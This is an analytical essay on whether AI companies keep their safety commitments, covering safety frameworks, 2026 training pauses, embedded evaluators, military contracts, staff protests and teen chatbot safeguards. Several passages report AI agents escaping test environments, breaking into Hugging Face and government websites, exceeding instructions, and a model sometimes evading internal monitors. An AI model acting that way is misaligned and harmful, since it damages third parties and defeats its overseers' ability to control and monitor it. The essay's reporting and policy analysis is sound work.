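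Some companies promise more than others in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks published by then. Nine companies said when they would hold back a release, and eight said when they would stop developing a model. Amazon, Naver and xAI made only the promise about releases, which would leave them free to keep training a dangerous model and using it internally. Only seven companies committed to tests that bring out a model's full capabilities, which matters because a weak test can leave almost any model scoring below a threshold.

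### The promise to stop

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and the company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

A smaller promise in the same document, to define level 4 by the time one of Anthropic's models reached level 3, failed first. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because its tests suggested that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy still did not define level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, and later that the policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered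 tests to warn of a model approaching level 4, and that these were missing. The framework did change Anthropic's conduct, since a test result led it to put stronger safeguards on a commercial product, but the company had also rewritten a specific promise before it had to keep it.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The reason given in the new text, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

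OpenAI's 2025 framework retains the promise to hold back but adds an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose that OpenAI would normally require safeguards worth 8 on an invented ten-point scale, and that a rival releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3. OpenAI could then go down to 4. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is widely available, a second adds less danger.

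The worry about competition behind both policies is serious, because a careful developer that falls behind loses much of its influence over the industry. But a developer nearly always has a rival that might carry on, so a promise with this exception protects people least when competition is fiercest, which is probably when they need it most.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, partly agrees with Anthropic's premise. He told Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". But he thinks governments should immediately stop companies from creating superhuman, autonomous systems, whereas Anthropic concluded that it should not bind itself to stop alone. Obsolete questioned what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic at least published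 its reasons in February, which is more honest than keeping a promise on paper and ignoring it.

### How standards can slip without a decision

A company can also lower its standards without changing its written policy. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to treat a breach of a safety norm as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. Eventually, those who wanted a delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

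Barkett and colleagues find four mechanisms behind the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. People under pressure to deliver treat caution as an obstacle, and organisations take past success as proof of safety. Departments fail to share information about hazards. Overseers grow close to the people they oversee, as when Boeing's employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was responsible for. Barkett and colleagues see all four mechanisms at AI companies, where safety staff may find a problem but lack the authority to stop a release.

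The inequality introduced earlier assumes that managers compare what they would lose by keeping a promise with what they would lose if caught breaking it. The NASA managers who approved the launch didn't need to make that comparison, because they sincerely thought the launch was safe. If AI companies make decisions the same way, raising the penalty for broken promises will change their behaviour less than the inequality implies.

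The paper is a conceptual account and does not measure whether standards at AI companies are falling. Barkett and colleagues say their cases, which they chose because they were thoroughly documented, show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. Anthropic's removal of its pledge is not a good example of the process, since the company made the change deliberately and explained it. A better example would be a developer that kept its wording but accepted weaker and weaker evidence that its safeguards were "sufficient".

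### What stopped in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Some of them escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit later investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days on site in total and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

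Over the next few months OpenAI and Anthropic announced a series of stops:

| Announced in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Did it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Until the work met them | Yes, and Astra went on release on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks | Yes |
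| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic, 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Not clear |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its most advanced models | Until it had more safeguards | Not clear |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Not clear |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Not yet due |

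OpenAI made the first stop because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, as it said on 7 August. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident in July, so the stop was not directly related to that incident. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which makes this the clearest case of a written rule changing what a developer did. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

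The August stops were limited. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets a score for each attempt. Smaller training runs continued during the pause. OpenAI lost at least two weeks on models it wanted to sell, but its own account is the only public evidence for the pause.

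OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, confirmed that it was, and released it 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists new protections, including stricter isolation and a test that models must pass before staff may use them internally. It says Astra respects security limits better than the previous model did, but could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI still decided that the safeguards were good enough. That may have been right, but the framework let OpenAI interpret "sufficiently" itself and did not require an outsider to agree.

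The September stops followed further incidents, in which agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. OpenAI said that training of its most advanced models would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In mid-November it asked METR to examine its largest reinforcement learning run. That request suggests that large runs had restarted or soon would.

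Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Altman played the decision down in an interview that Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν* summarises. He said the model was "a little worse" on some safety tests but posed no great danger, and that OpenAI had held it back mostly out of an excess of caution. The delay probably cost OpenAI less than delaying the original Astra would have, because customers could already use Astra. The company also had more than 20 other announcements for its developer conference that week.

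### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's August stops came after it, too, had reported models escaping from test environments. But Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the November delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve how well its models follow human values. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

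Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry whose American leaders are often only a few months apart. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes his promise to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited the internal use of another during testing. Smaller research projects continued.

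The most detailed criticism of the delay comes from Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin. Anthropic had meanwhile kept releasing new products, including Claude Fable 5.2. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

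The same post also gives the best reason to believe the delay happened. In October, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its share-sale prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would have exposed the company to legal claims. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. These disclosures partly answer the earlier question of whether the company would make the same case to investors as to the public. Anthropic told both about the delay, but it described the delay to investors as a risk rather than as the leadership it claimed in public.

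The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced with the delay has an exception for research on safety, alignment and security. Tech Trenches argues that the company will therefore decide itself which work qualifies, and notes that the essay names nobody to check that it waits the 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A rule with an outside judge would be much stronger than Anthropic's experiment, even with the same exception.

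Anthropic's record since February shows that a written pledge can be a poor guide to conduct. When it dropped its promise to pause that month, it was already holding back Mythos, a model with strong cyber skills, and it continued to do so until June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The company did this without the pledge, though the pledge would have given outsiders something to hold it to.

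### Are the promised evaluators in place?

Embedded evaluators could remove some of these doubts. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch the worst risks, because a model may do damage while its developer is using it internally. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, which testing the model cannot reveal. Apollo's argument fits the July incident, which happened well before any final test.

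Anthropic has largely kept its promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and internal tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

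OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, and Apollo's are among the most detailed. Apollo's team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and records, for four months |
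| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; for anyone else, Apollo must involve the company first |
| What the company may withhold | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Information whose release it considers technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property |
| Publication | No company approval, but limited redactions | After OpenAI removes confidential information |

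This falls short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been the company's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

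The assessors still have useful work to do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may also explain publicly what limited its work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the agreements while still saying they break the pledge. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

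Wide access does not guarantee that the public learns much. From August to the end of October, METR had already been studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that let the company redact anything not already public. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR wrote in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic's October terms allow fewer redactions and let METR say publicly if it considers them excessive.

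### What made the developers stop?

The incidents were probably the strongest cause of the stops in August and September. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason, and a person familiar with the companies told Axios that the attack had started a broader change in how they thought about scaling up safely. The attack also harmed a real victim, another company, whereas people campaigning about future risks usually have no victim to point to. The companies' own rules mattered too, most clearly when OpenAI restricted work on Astra before its release because of the Critical threshold.

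The influence of legal risk is harder to judge. California sued over the incident in November, after OpenAI's stops, but managers may have expected legal trouble much earlier. The White House was also working on a process for testing models before release, and OpenAI told officials in advance that it planned to delay Astra. By 30 November the restraint had also become politically useful. Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their voluntary pauses when calling for tighter rules.

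Paying customers seem to have wanted more AI rather than less. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. If training and customers compete for the same computers, a pause in training frees computers for customers, so OpenAI gives up less by pausing when computers are scarce. That doesn't show that OpenAI paused to free up computers, but it makes the September pause weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice.

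OpenAI slowed down in August while Meta accelerated, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic also delayed its next model without waiting for others to agree. Both were able to stop alone for a few weeks, which counts against the strongest version of the companies' argument about competition. This is little evidence that either could stop for a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years and probably an international agreement.

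Outside argument had its clearest effect on the access companies give evaluators. Researchers had said since at least January 2025 that testing only the finished model was not enough, but the companies promised evaluators employee-like access only after the summer's incidents. Most clothing brands similarly signed the Bangladesh accord only after Rana Plaza. Anthropic put most of its promise into practice within five weeks. OpenAI took nine weeks to produce a narrower version, and nobody outside the company could make it do more.

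## What can employees and customers force a developer to do?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, yet he was back within five days. So staff can force a frontier developer to reverse a decision. But these employees wanted Altman back, and many were waiting for a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. It is less clear whether staff can hold a developer to a norm that costs it money. The longest record on that question comes from military contracts.

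### What gives staff leverage, and what weakens it?

A developer relies on fairly few people who know how to train large models, and its rivals would hire most of them. Employees also see contract drafts, test results and launch dates that outsiders don't. Pi and colleagues found that groups of workers strengthened their challenges by drawing on this expertise and on their position inside the institution.

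Employees have less leverage when they own shares in the company. An engineer whose savings are mostly in her employer's shares loses money if her protest costs the company a large contract. Confidentiality terms can stop her from describing what she has seen, and the law protects only some whistleblowers. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and employees who expect more layoffs have good reason to keep quiet.

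AI may further weaken employees' leverage over developers. As models do more of the work of building their successors, a walkout will halt less of that work each year. Talking to journalists should remain effective for longer than walking out, because a journalist needs only one person who has seen the relevant document. But a company that needs fewer employees will also have fewer people who could come forward.

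### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google's staff learned early in 2018 that their company was working on it, and about 4,000 of them signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

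In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. That autumn Google withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

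This is one of the best examples of staff changing a developer's conduct. The contract was worth only about $15 million, but journalists obtained company emails in which managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, so Google would probably have stayed if nobody had objected. Staff didn't get everything they asked for. Google completed the contract and said in its principles that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

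Google's defence business then grew within those limits. In 2021 it joined Amazon in Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Neither contract clearly broke the pledge, which covered weapons and some surveillance but not computing for armed forces in general. Staff protested against Nimbus for years, and in April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices.

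Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Later that year, Google and other developers signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.

The pledge lasted nearly seven years and probably kept Google out of some work in that time. Unlike the Bangladesh accord, it had no means of enforcement, so to keep it, Google's staff would have had to win the argument again, when the company had much more defence business to lose. Their victory also did not end Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. Palantir, a defence technology company, now operates its successor, the Maven Smart System.

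### What did Anthropic refuse?

By 2025 Anthropic was doing a lot of work that the Google protesters of 2018 would have opposed. Claude was in use on classified networks, and Palantir had built it into Maven. A BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, describes analysts feeding satellite images and drone footage from Maven into Claude and other models to identify possible targets.

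In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic later said in a court petition that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have been talking about the company's ordinary terms rather than its last offer.

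Anthropic defended a much narrower norm than Google's staff had proposed eight years earlier. It accepted military work in general, including work that helped people choose targets, and objected only to weapons that kill without human control and to spying on its own country's population.

### What did the government do in return?

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to phase them out. Hegseth also declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the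 court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

The dispute went to two courts because Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. Anthropic (2026) describes both in its brief to the appeals court in Washington.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
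| First ruling | Blocked it temporarily on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Illegal, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon had acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's conduct in her ruling. Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology just before he called the company a danger, and officials kept discussing work with its Mythos model. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin concluded officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* adds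 that an internal Pentagon memo had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press.

The Washington judges took the restrictions themselves more seriously. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and government users had run into those refusals. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The court treated Anthropic's ability to enforce its limits as part of the danger, whereas critics usually complain that companies can't or won't enforce the limits they write.

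Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law to stop sabotage, for example by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling would leave contractors to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

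Lin's ruling does not make the Pentagon a customer again. She wrote that the department was free to choose its own supplier, so the most Anthropic can win is protection from punishment beyond the lost sale. That protection matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to keep a limit. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, about a quarter of one per cent of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. Anthropic mainly feared losing business from other companies that would drop Claude to protect their own defence contracts.

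### Did the Pentagon need Claude?

Anthropic also had some leverage, because the Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. The US and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, and people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still supporting operations there in late September, a month after the deadline. Officials had expected to move all classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools were not "plug and play".

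Anthropic could have made the military's move away from Claude harder by withdrawing the model in the middle of a war. Instead, it offered to help with the transition. That was probably wise, because cutting off the military would have supported the claim that nobody could rely on the company.

The delay also didn't keep the limits in place. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* summarises the interview). He said the change had not disrupted operations, though as a contractor he had a product to defend. If he is right, the Pentagon now uses Google's models for some of the work it used Claude for, possibly including work in the programme Google left in 2019.

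Anthropic's refusal was a costly decision about conduct. It changed what the company sold, but there is little sign that it changed what the Pentagon could do with AI. Another supplier can provide what one company refuses to, unless rivals also refuse or a law binds the customer.

### What did the rivals sign?

OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work in February, soon after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Altman said he was confident that the contract would keep OpenAI's technology out of domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. These limits sound like the ones Anthropic had asked for. The Pentagon most likely accepted them from OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to lawful use as the general standard and relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards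 to enforce the limits. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would still apply if the government changed the law or read it differently.

Many of OpenAI's users objected to the deal. Some deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. Within days OpenAI announced additional wording against intentional surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the deal. This is the only contract in the dispute whose terms visibly changed after a protest. The change was modest. It clarified a limit that Altman said the contract already contained, and a ban on intentional surveillance does not cover data about Americans that agencies collect while pursuing someone else.

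OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among the signatories, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* by Alex Turner, a researcher who later resigned. Retired military officers, former judges, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations filed briefs as well, but this unusually broad coalition still lost in Washington.

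Customers therefore pushed both for and against limits. Consumers and some businesses could reward a company for its limits by switching to it, but each is small and acts alone. The Pentagon is a single buyer that can also forbid its contractors to deal with a supplier. Anthropic survived the loss partly because it had so many other customers, whereas a developer that depended on government contracts could hardly have refused the Pentagon.

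### Why did a second Google letter fail?

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that on a classified network Google could neither see how the military used its models nor stop a use it objected to. Their argument is strong, because a limit that nobody at the company can check depends entirely on the customer's good faith.

The next day The Information reported that Google had signed the agreement. It allowed use for "any lawful government purpose", according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks.

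| | Letter of 2018 | Letter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000, from some 85,000 employees | More than 600, from about 190,000 |
| Demand | Leave Project Maven and never build warfare technology | Refuse all classified work |
| Business at stake | One small contract that managers hoped would grow | An established defence business |
| What the Pentagon could do if Google refused | Find another supplier | Find another supplier, and perhaps blacklist Google |
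| Result | Google let the contract expire and published a pledge | Google signed the agreement |

About one employee in twenty signed the first letter and only one in three hundred signed the second. But many of the second letter's signatories worked at Google DeepMind, and Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reports that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. These employees are harder to replace than most. The second letter may have come too late, since Google had been negotiating for weeks and may already have decided.

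Too much had changed since 2018 for the comparison to show which difference mattered most, but the government's treatment of Anthropic probably mattered a lot. Google's managers had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. Google had a large cloud business to protect, so the government could now threaten it with something worse than staff leaving.

Turner tried to make it harder, from the inside, for Google to sign. He drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, nobody evaluated his framework, and the company signed quietly. Hassabis then maintained that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", which is hard to reconcile with the deletion of the weapons pledge a year earlier. But he defended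 the deal as consistent with the principles instead of saying that Google had outgrown them, which suggests that the company was still a little embarrassed by the old norm.

Turner also addresses the objection that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework anyway. It probably would have, given how it treated Anthropic. But if Google had refused, the Pentagon would have had one fewer replacement for Claude, and if OpenAI and xAI had refused too, it would have had to bargain or rely on weaker models. Staff at one company can't bring that about alone. The brief supporting Anthropic is the closest that staff at different companies have come to acting together on a military contract. The employees' letter of July 2026 also had signatories from more than one company, but it was about the pace of development.

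Resignations followed the Google deal. A director left in June and accused management of having lost its "moral compass", as Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in October the BBC spoke to several people who had left Google DeepMind or were preparing to. Google has not withdrawn from the agreement. Each departure also removes an objector from the company, so resigning one at a time may make the company easier to manage.

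### OpenAI's exit agreements

A smaller dispute at OpenAI went much better for the staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or disclose the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

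Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

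The press exposure almost certainly caused the change. OpenAI had used the agreements for years and dropped them within days of the coverage, with no lawsuit or new law in between. But it also had very little to lose. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, so it gave up only the ability to threaten this, and no important customer wanted it to silence former employees.

The change was also unusually easy to check. Former staff received the release in writing, and any of them could show it to a lawyer or a journalist. If OpenAI had later tried to cancel someone's shares, that person would have known at once and had a strong reason to say so. A promise about classified work is much harder to check, because the people best placed to notice a breach work for the customer and may commit a crime by reporting it.

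The reversal still depended on somebody refusing to sign before OpenAI gave any indication that it would back down, and few employees can afford to do what Kokotajlo did. It also left ordinary confidentiality duties in place, so former staff could give their opinion of OpenAI but not disclose its secrets. Even so, it removed one of the restraints on employees' leverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking developers not to punish people who raise concerns about risk.

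## Do visible harms to users bring faster changes?

The employees and campaigners who objected to weapons work or fast training were mostly trying to prevent harm to other people. Bereaved parents who sued chatbot companies, and women whom Grok had digitally undressed in photographs, had already been harmed themselves. Developers responded to some of their complaints within days, but outside testers often found that the new safeguards covered only part of the problem.

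### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Character.AI added warnings and, by December, a separate model for teenagers, but minors could still have open-ended chats with its characters for most of another year. In late October 2025 the company said it would end these chats for under-18s from 25 November, 21 months after Setzer's death.

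OpenAI moved faster after a similar lawsuit. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued the company on 26 August, alleging that long conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI announced parental controls a week later and released them at the end of September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours, and get an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

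Others besides Raine's parents were pressing for this. Reuters had reported earlier in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harming children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then met OpenAI and wrote to its board. According to Mondaq, they said OpenAI's restructuring plan was "subject to review" and cited news reports linking chatbots to recent suicides.

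That letter went out on 5 September, three days after OpenAI announced the controls, so it can't have prompted the announcement, though it may have kept the company to its timetable. California's later agreement with OpenAI included a clause on teenagers. OpenAI may have been working on the controls before anyone sued, which would help explain how it released them so quickly. So many demands arrived within a fortnight that nobody outside the company can say which mattered most.

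Meta said on 29 August that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would close its AI characters to teenagers until it had a new version with parental controls.

OpenAI kept adding safeguards too. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* lists additional links to crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break, a system that sends sensitive conversations to more cautious models, and another that guesses which users are minors. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sex.

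### Did the safeguards for teenagers work?

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and on 7 October 2026 called it an "unacceptable risk". Oregon's attorney general cites the results in a complaint quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The testers sent more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases the chatbot offered no help, whether a hotline, a named professional or a general medical resource.

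OpenAI disputed the method, arguing that the testers may have run some tests before the parental controls were fully active, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. That could explain why a parent got no alert, but it does not explain well why a hotline number was missing, since a teenager in crisis needs one whether or not parental controls are on. The test cannot show whether ChatGPT had improved since 2025 because there is no earlier score for comparison. But it does show that 13 months after the Raine lawsuit, a product built for teenagers still lacked a safeguard as basic as reliably providing a hotline number.

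At least 11 states were also dissatisfied and have sued OpenAI over harm to users. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. Texas sued on 23 October and Oregon on 17 November. *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026) describes the Oregon case as part of mounting litigation from states. No court has yet ruled on whether the states' allegations are true.

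Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that some of the allegations may concern events before the teenage version of ChatGPT came out. The states reply that adding safeguards doesn't prove the chatbot is now safe enough. Texas also complains that the parental controls are optional and send alerts only in limited circumstances, and that the free version does not verify users' ages.

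### How xAI restricted Grok's images

On 24 December 2025, Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could have Grok edit any image posted there. They didn't need the poster's permission, according to Harrison Dupré's timeline in *Live Coverage*. Within a week, large numbers of users were asking Grok to put women and girls in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

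In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days to 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and found 101 that sexualised children. It extrapolated from this that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images in all.

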